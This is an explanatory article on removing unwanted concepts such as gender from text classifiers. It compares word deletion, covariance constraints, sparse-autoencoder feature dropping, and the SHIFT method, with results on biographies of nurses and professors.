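# Removing unwanted concepts from a classifier: dropping or penalising sparse features, compared with concept erasure

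## What is an unwanted concept in a classifier, and why is it hard to remove?

A text classifier assigns labels to text, such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers train it on labelled examples, and it learns whatever patterns in the input help predict the labels, including unwanted ones. If most of the nurses in the training data are women, a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies will learn to treat signs that the subject is a woman as evidence for "nurse". Gender is then an unwanted concept, meaning a property of the input that the classifier should not rely on, however well it predicts the label in training.

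Researchers have developed two broad kinds of method for removing unwanted concepts. One splits the classifier's input into many small features that a person can interpret, then drops the unwanted ones or penalises the classifier for using them. The other uses examples labelled for the concept to erase it from the input. These methods exist because simply deleting the unwanted information works badly, and it is unclear what to delete from the inputs that most classifiers now receive.

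### Embeddings and classifier heads

In an older kind of text classifier, each word in the vocabulary has its own column in the input data. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of classifiers that predict people's occupations from their biographies, uses one of these. Each biography becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 in the column of every word that occurs in it. (Other versions use word counts, or counts weighted by how rare the word is.) The classifier learns one weight per column. A developer who doesn't want it to use the word "she" can delete that column and retrain.

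Most text classifiers now start from a language model instead. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer, with later layers taking in more of the context. The developer then needs a single vector for the whole text. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token's vector from the 16th of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) averages the vectors of all the tokens at the next-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. The single vector that represents the text is called its embedding, written x.

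On top of the embedding sits the classifier head, a small model that predicts the label. In its commonest form it is a logistic regression with a vector of weights θ, one per coordinate of x:

probability of label 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x))

The score θ·x is the sum of each coordinate of x multiplied by its weight in θ, and most implementations also add a constant. The classifier predicts label 1 if the score is positive and label 0 if it is negative. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts only θ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability that the head gave to the correct label).

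The head's output depends on the embedding only through that one score. Suppose that replacing a man's biography with an otherwise similar woman's shifts the embedding by a vector g. The score then shifts by θ·g, so the swap makes no difference exactly when θ is perpendicular to g. But the developer isn't given g, and no single coordinate of x represents gender. Wu and colleagues explain that each coordinate helps represent many unrelated concepts. Deleting one would therefore slightly damage many concepts without removing any.

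### Reasons for removal

People often remove a concept to make a classifier more accurate on new data. Wu and colleagues give the example of disease diagnosis, where the hospital's name or the appointment date can bias a classifier. If one hospital supplied most of the pneumonia cases, its name predicts pneumonia very well in the training data but is useless at another hospital.

Fairness is another reason to remove a concept, and it applies even if the concept remains predictive everywhere. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, women were 14.6% of the surgeons. Their word-column classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it found. A recruiter who searched with such a tool would see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

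A concept may also be unwanted for legal reasons. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) describes two tests that anti-discrimination law typically applied at the time. A decision process shows disparate treatment if it bases decisions on the sensitive attribute itself, and disparate impact if its outcomes fall disproportionately on one group, whatever the inputs were. For disparate impact, the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported a rule of thumb that the rate of favourable decisions in one group should be at least 80% of the rate in the other. Some restrictions on using information are unrelated to discrimination. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) mentions stock-trading rules that restrict the use of insider information and privacy policies that restrict the use of customer data.

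### Direct and indirect influence

Suppose the developers of a job-recommendation system delete the gender field from every applicant's profile. This removes the direct influence of gender on the prediction, through the field itself, but not its indirect influence through everything else in the profile that correlates with gender. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the profile still includes the applicant's name, Alice, which is correlated with gender.

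Most of an unwanted concept's influence can be indirect, through other features that correlate with it. Kamishima and colleagues describe an experiment in predicting from census records whether a person has a high income. In the data, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. A simple probabilistic classifier with access to the gender column widened the gap to 34 points in its predictions. Without the column, the gap was still 28 points.

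Free text offers far more such routes than a census form. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from their biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that occupation would not reveal gender. Random guessing would score 50%, but a classifier on word columns reached 65.5% and a neural network 68.2%. The words most predictive of gender in the network included "women", "husband" and "mother". Those could be deleted as well, but so many words correlate with gender to some degree that they judged it infeasible to delete them all.

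After the deletion, the occupation classifiers had smaller gender gaps and about the same overall accuracy. Large gaps remained in some occupations, though, and they still tended to favour whichever gender was already in the majority. The researchers also took a network trained only on biographies without pronouns and tested it on biographies with the pronouns left in. It put much more weight on "she" than a network trained with pronouns did. They attribute this to the word vectors that both networks took as input, in which the vector for "she" resembles those of words the first network had already learned to use. This allowed the first network to respond to "she" even though the word was absent from its training data.

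### Constraining the prediction

If the input cannot be cleaned column by column, one can put a condition on the output. Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the classifier's score:

Cov(z, θ·x) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(θ·xᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, zᵢ is the sensitive attribute of person i (say 1 for a woman and 0 for a man), z̄ is the average of all the zᵢ, and θ·xᵢ is person i's score. Training chooses θ to minimise the usual loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c, where c is a threshold the developer sets.

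For an attribute with two values, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of women and m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of women and men. The constraint therefore caps the gap between the two averages. If half the people are women and the averages are 1.0 and −0.6, the covariance is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4; a threshold of 0.1 would force the gap down from 1.6 to 0.4. The cap applies whether the gap comes from a gender field or indirectly from names like Alice. The covariance is linear in θ, which keeps the training problem convex, and the finished classifier needs no gender field to make a decision. The constraint does not guarantee equal rates of favourable decisions, because groups with equal average scores can still have different shares above the cut-off. On their data, Zafar and colleagues found that lower covariance went with more equal rates, but they had no formula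 connecting the two.

Kamishima and colleagues had earlier added a penalty of the same kind to the training loss, using mutual information where Zafar and colleagues use covariance. Mutual information is zero only when prediction and attribute are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than zero covariance. But their classifier has a separate set of weights for each value of the attribute, so it needs a person's gender as an input to make a prediction.

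The covariance formula works even if the columns of x have no individual meaning, so it can be applied directly to embeddings when every training example has a gender label. Labelling is the difficult part, because a toxicity classifier might rely on any of a thousand phrases that nobody thought to list, let alone label. A developer could replace z with automatically discovered features, but Wu and colleagues argue that each feature occurs so rarely that estimating its average would take tens of thousands of training examples.

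### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

Those automatically discovered features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns, without any labels, to rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder computes an activation aⱼ for every entry j in the dictionary, meaning how strongly that entry is present, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions vⱼ in those proportions:

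a = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_C v_C + b′

W, b and b′ are learned parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. C, the size of the dictionary, is much larger than the number of coordinates in x. Marks and colleagues use a dictionary 64 times as large, and Wu and colleagues use one with 65,536 entries. A sparse feature is one dictionary entry, with its activation and its decoder direction.

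Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖x − x̂‖ + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_C|)

The first part, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt embedding x̂ is from the original x. With so many directions available, the network could rebuild x in many different ways. The second part, the L1 term, penalises total activation, which in practice leaves most entries at zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. Another way to get sparsity is to keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. Wu and colleagues do this with K = 20, so each embedding is rebuilt from at most 20 of the 65,536 directions.

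Developers hope that an entry which rarely activates does so for one recognisable reason, and some entries do. Marks and colleagues show a feature of Pythia-70M that activates on female-related words in biographies of women, and another that activates on words about nursing, such as "RN". With features like these, the developer again has something close to the old word columns, a list of items to inspect and delete. However, the list is incomplete, because the SAEs of Marks and colleagues left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. The developer cannot remove any trace of gender in that remainder by deleting an entry.

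With a linear probe, by contrast, the researcher names the concept first, collects texts labelled for it, and trains a linear classifier to predict it from the embeddings. If the probe beats a constant guess on unseen texts, the embeddings carry the concept in a form that a linear model can use. A probe is the same kind of model as a classifier head, but it predicts gender instead of occupation, and some papers call the head itself a probe. The drawback for Wu and colleagues is that every suspected concept needs its own labelled dataset. A probe's failure is also weaker evidence than its success, because a non-linear model might still recover the concept.

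### Nurses and professors

Much of the testing uses a smaller version of a dataset of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web. The full dataset has 397,340 biographies across 28 occupations. Each biography's occupation label comes from its first sentence ("Nancy Lee is a registered nurse"), which the classifier does not see, and its gender label comes from the pronouns. The researchers acknowledge that treating gender as binary is a simplification.

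Marks and colleagues kept two occupations and trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicts the label perfectly, and nothing in the labels indicates whether the classifier is meant to learn gender or profession. Their balanced test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender carries no information about profession. The covariance constraint doesn't help with this training set because gender and profession are the same column of numbers, so any score that has zero covariance with gender also has zero covariance with profession.

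Overall accuracy understates the damage in this set-up. A classifier that had learned only gender would label every female professor a nurse and every male nurse a professor, but would still be right half the time. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender, which would be zero for this classifier.

| Head trained on | Profession accuracy | Predictions that match gender | Worst-group accuracy |
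|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors and female nurses only | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These are the results of Marks and colleagues on the balanced test set, before any remedy. The middle column shows how often the head's predictions match gender, with "nurse" for a woman and "professor" for a man. Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns determine the accuracy on each half of the test set. The head trained on the skewed data was right about 99% of the time on people who fit the pattern in that data, and about 25% of the time on those who didn't.

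### Using a concept and revealing it

Both heads in the table take embeddings produced in the same way by the same frozen language model. The first head used gender, so the embeddings must have contained information about it. The second head's predictions matched gender no more often than chance, so it did not use the concept, even though its input still contained that information.

Stopping a classifier from using a concept and keeping its embeddings from revealing that concept are separate goals. A classifier does not use a concept if the concept does not affect its predictions, and we can check this with a balanced test set. An embedding does not reveal a concept if a probe, which is a predictor trained to recover the concept from the embedding, fails to do so. Kamishima and colleagues made an early version of this distinction. They used the term "latent prejudice" for cases where the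 inputs depend on the sensitive attribute but the prediction does not, and they set it aside because laws requiring its removal were rare.

If no predictor can recover gender from an embedding x, the head cannot use gender either. But training a head to ignore gender does not remove gender from the embedding, because it changes the head's weights θ and leaves x as it was. A head that ignores the hospital's name is enough for a diagnosis tool that has to work at a second hospital. A company that passes its embeddings to a contractor has no control over θ, so if it has promised to keep its customers' gender private, it needs embeddings from which the contractor cannot recover gender.

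## How are the unwanted sparse features found, and what does the search miss?

To drop or penalise unwanted features, developers first have to find them in a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries. They can have a language model read examples of each feature and grade it, or rank the features by their effect on the classifier and inspect only the top of the list. If they have labels for the unwanted concept, they can also rank the features by how closely they track those labels. But these searches can only find features that the SAE has learned, and some concepts have no feature of their own.

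### Grading by a language model

Wu and colleagues begin by fitting the SAE to the task. They first train it on about 711,000 user queries on general subjects. Close to half of its 65,536 features then never activate on the task's own texts, and the rest reconstruct those texts poorly. (A feature that never activates is called dead.) The second round of training puts the dead features to work on the part that the others miss. For each embedding x, the SAE computes its usual reconstruction x̂, and the 20 dead features that respond most strongly to x then try to reconstruct the residual r = x − x̂. The training loss becomes

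SAE loss + 0.1 × ‖r − r̂‖

where r̂ is the dead features' attempt at r.

| Task | Dead features, before → after | Reconstruction error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic messages | 29,498 → 12,185 | 0.447 → 0.229 |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | 27,796 → 15,860 | 0.505 → 0.345 |
| Diagnosing disease | 33,985 → 25,056 | 0.501 → 0.334 |

The normalised mean squared error, which is zero for a perfect reconstruction, fell by a third to a half, and the number of dead features fell by 26% to 59%.

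Next, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, reads the ten text spans that most strongly activate a feature, each up to 32 tokens long. It summarises what they have in common, or answers "Cannot Tell" if it finds no pattern, and checks the summary against the spans in a separate conversation. Finally, it grades the feature's relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", using a human-written rubric. For toxicity, it gave a "Yes" to a feature for requests to find someone's home address and a "No" to a feature for the word "According".

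The paper gives two different cut-offs. In the main text, a feature is unwanted if it has a clear meaning and gets any grade but "Yes". In the appendix, it is unwanted if its grade is lower than "Probably". Features graded "Probably" are therefore unwanted only under the first rule, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code to see which rule produced the results.

Ten spans can also be weak evidence of what a feature represents. For the home-address feature, five of the ten are the same sentence. GPT-4o-mini summarised another feature as being about repairing things, but its spans break off at "fix a chipped fing", "How do I paint fing" and "Can I save dried out", which look more like questions about fingernails and nail polish. The grade of "No" was still right. A third feature was graded "Yes" as a sign of planned theft, though three of its spans read "I'm planning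 a trip to an am". In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the labelling model more evidence by showing it ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, but they still had to relabel some features.

This method needs no labels for the unwanted concept, and developers don't have to anticipate features such as "According". But a rubric about relevance catches only irrelevant features. A developer who wants to remove a concept for fairness has to name it in the instructions, and the wording matters. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for picking out features that reveal a user's gender. It lists pronouns, gendered names and titles, and tells the model to leave out features with only weak or indirect associations. This instruction is sensible for guessing a user's gender but poorly suited to removing gender from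 a classifier, because much of gender's influence is indirect.

A developer who doesn't know which unwanted concepts to name can first look for suspicious correlations in the data. Jiang and colleagues search for pairs of features that often occur in the same documents but have largely unrelated labels. In 5,000 internet comments, they found that features for offensive language tended to occur alongside features for race, gender and religion. A toxicity classifier trained on those comments could easily learn to treat any mention of a religion as evidence of toxicity.

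### Ranking by effect on the classifier

Grading a whole dictionary means tens of thousands of judgements, most of them about features that the classifier ignores. The alternative is to train the classifier head first and see which features it relies on. Feature j adds aⱼvⱼ to the reconstructed embedding, so it adds aⱼ(vⱼ·θ) to the head's score. What matters for telling two classes apart is how much this contribution differs between them on average. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, call this the feature's attribution score:

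attribution = (v·θ)(a_pos − a_neg)

Here a_pos and a_neg are the feature's average activations on the two classes. Suppose the head separates nurses from professors, and a feature for female-related words has v·θ = 0.5 and average activations of 2.0 for nurses and 0.2 for professors. Its attribution is 0.5 × (2.0 − 0.2) = 0.9. A feature for nursing terms with v·θ = 0.4 and averages of 1.5 and 0 has an attribution of 0.6. A feature for commas with v·θ = 0.8 has an attribution of 0 if it averages 3.0 in both classes. The attributions of all the features add up to the gap between the two classes' average scores on the reconstructed embeddings. The ranking therefore shows how the head tells the classes apart, except for anything it uses from the part of the embeddings that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

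The ranking uses only the task labels, so it cannot tell a wanted feature from an unwanted one. In the example, gender and nursing both rank near the top. A person then reads the top features and marks the unwanted ones, as in SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues applied to their nurses and professors. How far down the list to read is an open problem. Karvonen and colleagues raised the number of features until their SAEs gave clearly different results, and found that larger models needed more. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) chooses the features jointly instead. It trains a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature to reproduce a probe's output with as few features as possible. In its experiment, 30 features had final weights above 0.5.

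Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human reader with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, they gave it the five texts that activated the feature most, out of 10,000 random web texts, and the five tokens that the feature most promotes in the language model's output. Claude then scored the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. It often gave related features a 0, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. They also labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompts where its scores differed from their labels. After that, agreement between Claude and the human labels was κ = 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

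Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and Karvonen and colleagues took anything above 0.4 as reasonable. Their true figures may be a little lower, since they seem to have measured agreement on the same examples they used to adjust the prompts. People don't agree perfectly on such questions either. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that two people agreed on 81% of examples in a yes-or-no labelling task for explanations of another part of language models. This gives a κ of only 0.49, because luck alone would have produced about 62% agreement. The κ between a person and the model was 0.60, with error margins wide enough that the two values could be equal.

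Newer automated judges do better at related tasks, but the results still depend on which judge the developer uses. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two people and an automated system decide whether explanations of 40 features should pass. The system agreed with one person in 95% of cases and with the other in 92.5%, and the two people agreed with each other in 92.5%. But when GPT-5.6-Sol re-scored explanations of 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged, 13% to 20% of the pass decisions changed, depending on the kind of explanation. A developer could run two judges and personally review the features on which they disagree.

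Attribution also measures only how one trained head uses the features. After the features with the most influence on that head are removed, a newly trained head can use others that had little effect on the first.

### Ranking by correlation with labels

If the unwanted concept is labelled, a program can select the features without a judge. It computes the correlation between each feature's activation and the label, then selects the features with the strongest correlations, positive or negative. In a variant, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for the concept and rank the features by their attribution to that probe.

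In a training set of male professors and female nurses, the features that correlate best with gender include the ones for nursing. To tell the two apart, the developer needs labelled texts that also include female professors and male nurses.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two ways of choosing which features to remove from Google's open language model Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of names or occupations and asked it to assign a race, gender or education level to each. In every layer, they removed either the 100 features with the largest effect on the model's answer (attribution) or the 100 that correlated most strongly with the demographic label (correlation). They measured bias as the divergence between the model's answers and a reference distribution, which was uniform for race and gender and came from US labour statistics for education.

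Attribution worked better for race and gender. Removing the features that mattered most for predicting race from names cut racial bias about occupations by 34.2%, while accuracy on the name task fell by 2.1%. The equivalent for gender cut bias by 6.1% and slightly raised accuracy. For education, however, attribution raised bias by 75.5%, while correlation lowered it by 30.7%. Without the features that attribution had picked, the model answered "Bachelor's" for almost every occupation. Shan and Mueller conclude that the method has to suit the concept. Their figures come from a model's written answers and may not carry over to a classifier head, but they are a good reason to test any selection of features before relying on it.

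Another weakness of correlation is that the best-correlated feature may respond only to a few telltale words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features that activate more on texts containing reasoning than on other texts. Most of them also activated when the researchers inserted a few words typical of reasoning into texts without any. The feature that best tracks gender in biographies might similarly respond only to "she", in which case removing it would not remove the gender information in "husband" and "mother".

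### Split and absorbed concepts

A dictionary may have no general feature for a concept, only several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with one feature for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation, and notes that larger dictionaries split concepts more. Gender could be spread over features such as those for pronouns, first names and family roles. A single feature can also combine gender with another concept, as in the "human and male" features that *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes in image models.

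When a concept is split across many features, it is hard to know when to stop selecting them. *AudioSAE* (2026) applies SAEs with 6,144 features to models that process speech. For traits with two values, such as the speaker's gender, 10 to 150 features held most of the information, but removing a trait's information completely required suppressing about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary. A developer who stops selecting once the features predict the concept well will therefore stop much too early to remove the concept completely.

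In feature absorption, a general feature does exist but has gaps. In an example from *Tree SAE*, a feature for female names activates on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. The training loss rewards this, as Chanin and colleagues showed in a result that the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. Let w₁ be the direction for "female name" and w₂ the direction for "Lily", each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. The embedding is w₁ for other female names and w₁ + w₂ for Lily. Two dictionaries both reconstruct it perfectly:

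- The first has the directions w₁ and w₂. For Lily, both features activate with strength 1, so the total activation is 2.
- The second has the directions w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2. For Lily, only the second feature activates, with strength √2 ≈ 1.41.

The second dictionary has a lower L1 penalty because its total activation is lower. It also suits an SAE that limits the number of active features, because it needs only one feature for Lily. If the developer drops the "female name" feature, Mary's embedding loses its female component, but Lily's doesn't change, because that feature was never active for her. Her female component is inside a feature that a judge would probably label "the name Lily". According to the survey, dictionaries in one broad comparison had average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones.

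Researchers have tried to fix this by changing how they train the SAE. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before the language model reads it. This breaks up words that usually appear together, so the SAE benefits less from merging them. With 20 active features per token, masking raised the absorption score (higher means less absorption) from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B. Masking helped less when more features were active, and it slightly lowered the score on Gemma at 80 and 160. Allowing more active features helped more than masking. On Pythia, going from 20 to 160 without masking raised the score to 97.4. *C2R* (2026) instead adds a penalty to the SAE's loss for spreading one concept over several redundant features.

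### Rare and inseparable concepts

An SAE benefits little from reserving a feature for something that rarely appears in its training data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of purple underparts, which very few birds have in a collection of photographs. None of the four images retrieved for that concept showed them. An SAE could also miss a hospital's name that appears in a handful of training texts, even if the name is very useful to the classifier. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that compensates for the slow learning of rare features. It detected them better than ordinary SAEs did on synthetic data, where the researchers know the true features.

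Frequency doesn't help if two concepts always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such concepts. General text contains plenty of female professors, so an SAE trained on it can learn gender and profession separately. Fine-tuning on the task's own data, as Wu and colleagues do, could be riskier, because if every nurse in that data is a woman, the revived features may well combine gender and profession.

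### Different dictionaries from different seeds

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. To see how much the seed matters, researchers train two SAEs on the same data with different seeds and pair the features whose directions are most similar. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as paired if the cosine between its direction and the closest one in the other SAE exceeds 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when each embedding could use 64 features, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256.

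One reason is that the loss doesn't determine the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which every embedding is a multiple of one direction v. Take a direction u perpendicular to v. An SAE can represent v as the sum of two features:

0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u

The u parts cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect. Another SAE can do the same with a different perpendicular direction u′, and its features then have a cosine of only 0.25 with the features of the first. The proof shows that this overlap can be arbitrarily small. Splitting v this way also makes it risky to remove features one at a time. If a developer drops only the first feature of the pair, half of v remains, and the embedding gains a new component of −0.87u.

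Even features that point the same way may do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image model and then, separately, its partner from an SAE with another seed. The removals counted as equivalent if their effects on the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Depending on the model and layer, 12% to 70% of the pairs passed. To predict which pairs would pass, Li compared what the two features add at the layer itself:

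error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely their activations match across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error threshold for passing is 0.25. Two features with identical directions and equal strength (c = r = 1) but ρ = 0.8 have an error of 0.4 and fail, because they activate on partly different inputs. This rule predicted the wrong outcome for at most 1.3% of the pairs on the first set of test images.

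A list of unwanted features is therefore valid only for the dictionary it came from, and a developer who retrains the SAE has to search again. But the instability may matter less than one would expect from these numbers. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information useful for prediction. It also found that the unstable features have little effect individually, and that groups of them span much the same space in every run. Removing a group's whole space should then depend less on the seed than removing its features one by one.

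In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) target the instability directly by forcing the dot product of each feature's decoder direction and its row of the encoder matrix W to equal 1. Dictionaries trained from different seeds then resembled each other more, and the share of dead features fell from about 20% to almost none in a dictionary of 4,096 features. Brzozowski and Chung also argue that archetypal SAEs, an earlier remedy, only seemed stable because every run began from the same starting point.

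### The unreconstructed remainder

Neither a judge nor a ranking of features can find an unwanted concept in the part of an embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct, because no feature represents that part. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) drops features in the usual way, by subtracting them from the original embedding. This method deliberately keeps the unreconstructed part, along with any trace of the unwanted concept in it. Wu and colleagues' SAEs still had normalised reconstruction errors of 0.23 to 0.34 after fine-tuning.

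Even an SAE with a smaller reconstruction error could miss an unwanted concept. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error does not measure whether something can still be predicted from the reconstruction. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and gender shifts each embedding by +0.1 or −0.1 along a direction in which nothing else varies. Gender then contributes 0.01 to the variance. If the total variance is 10, an SAE can leave gender out of its reconstruction and still explain 99.9% of the variance, while a linear probe on the part it leaves out identifies everyone's gender correctly.

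*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that much of the remainder consists of ordinary linear features that the SAE never learned, which researchers call "dark matter". It trains SAEs on text from a single domain so that the dictionary has room for that domain's details. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning has a similar aim. Neither method guarantees that a particular concept is absent from the embeddings after the selected features are removed. A developer can check by training a linear probe for the concept on those embeddings, but this requires the labels that the first two search methods were meant to avoid.

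## What happens when the unwanted features are dropped from the representation?

Once developers have a list of unwanted features, the most direct remedy is to drop them before they reach the classifier head. In tests on biographies of nurses and professors, a head retrained without the unwanted features was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, which suggests that the remedy works. But deleting gendered words from the biographies worked about as well, so these tests are weak evidence that the remedy needs sparse features.

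### Ways to drop a feature

The simplest way is to subtract the contribution aⱼvⱼ of every unwanted feature from the original embedding:

x̃ = x − (sum of aⱼvⱼ over the unwanted features)

The part of x that the sparse features do not reconstruct stays in x. *Decodability is Not Causality* subtracts features at one layer of a language model and runs the later layers on the edited vectors, without retraining. It also subtracts an equal number of random features, to check that any effect comes from the chosen features rather than from simply changing the vectors.

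If the head stays the same, dropping features removes exactly their contribution from its score. In the earlier example, a feature for female-related words has v·θ = 0.5 and average activations of 2.0 for nurses and 0.2 for professors. Dropping it lowers the average nurse's score by 1.0 and the average professor's by 0.1, which narrows the gap between the professions by 0.9, as intended. But with equal numbers of each, the average score also falls by 0.55. The head's cut-off is still zero, so it now labels some nurses as professors. The developer can avoid this by setting the feature to its overall average of 1.1 instead of zero, which lowers the average nurse's score by 0.45 and raises the average professor's by the same amount. Retraining the head also works, because it learns a new constant.

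A second way is to set features to zero inside the language model, often at many layers, as did Shan and Mueller, who had no head to retrain. Zeroing an early feature for "she" changes what later layers compute from it. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) works on an image model, one layer at a time. It drops every feature whose average activation on images with the unwanted cue exceeds its average on images without the cue by at least a threshold τ. A low τ drops many features and can harm groups that the model already classified well. The researchers therefore tried values from 0.000001 to 1 to find one that helped the worst-performing group without harming the others too much.

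The third way is to train the head directly on the SAE's activations instead of the embedding, with one weight per feature, and delete the unwanted columns as one would have deleted the column for "she". The head receives nothing from the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it can't pick up gender there, but it also loses any useful information in that part.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, delete columns before they train the head. They want an auditor to be able to inspect their detector of AI-written text, so they drop every feature whose automatic description poorly predicts when it activates. The effect on performance depended on the SAE. On one set of unfamiliar texts, a head using a general-purpose SAE fell from 88.9 to 80.9 in F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many AI texts the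 detector catches with how often the texts it flags are AI-written. With an SAE fine-tuned on the task's texts, F1 was 92.2 both before and after the deletion.

### The four steps of SHIFT

Marks and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 as SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. Most earlier remedies needed labelled examples in which the unwanted concept predicts the label less well than the intended one does. SHIFT is for developers who have no such examples and may not even know what the unwanted concept is. It has four steps:

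1. Find the sparse features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each one and mark those that are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the marked features to zero whenever the language model processes a text.
4. Optionally, retrain the head on the same training data.

The first step is harder than ranking features at a single layer, because SHIFT uses SAEs throughout the network. Each layer of Pythia-70M has three: one for the output of each of its two main components, and one for the running total that the layer passes on. Another SAE covers the vectors at the model's input. A feature's effect is the change in the head's loss when its activation becomes zero:

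effect = (loss with aⱼ set to zero) − (original loss)

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. Marks and colleagues instead estimate it by multiplying the slope of the loss with respect to aⱼ by the size of the change in aⱼ. A single slope is often misleading for features in early layers, where many non-linear steps lie between the feature and the loss, so they combine the slopes at ten points between the feature's actual activation and zero. In the nurses-and-professors classifier, 67 features had an effect above their threshold.

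For each of the 67 features, they looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. Many of the features respond to gendered pronouns or names, and a few respond to nursing or academic language. They judged 55 to be irrelevant and set them to zero, but kept the part of the activations that the SAEs don't reconstruct. They then retrained only the head, again on male professors and female nurses. The only labels they used were the profession labels in that skewed training set.

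### Results on nurses and professors

| Method | Profession accuracy | Predictions that match gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Zeroing 55 features (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining the head | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
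| Zeroing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Most of the improvement came from zeroing the features. The head's accuracy rose from about 25% to 84.5% on people who don't fit the pattern in the training data, and fell to 92.5% on those who do. Retraining then raised accuracy to about 91% on the first group and 95% on the second. Zeroing 55 random features from the dictionaries changed almost nothing.

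A concept bottleneck is an alternative method in which the developer chooses the concepts the head may use, rather than removing unwanted ones. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar each biography's embedding was to the model's vector for each keyword. They then trained a head on those 20 similarities alone. This method needs no SAE, but the developer has to know which concepts are relevant.

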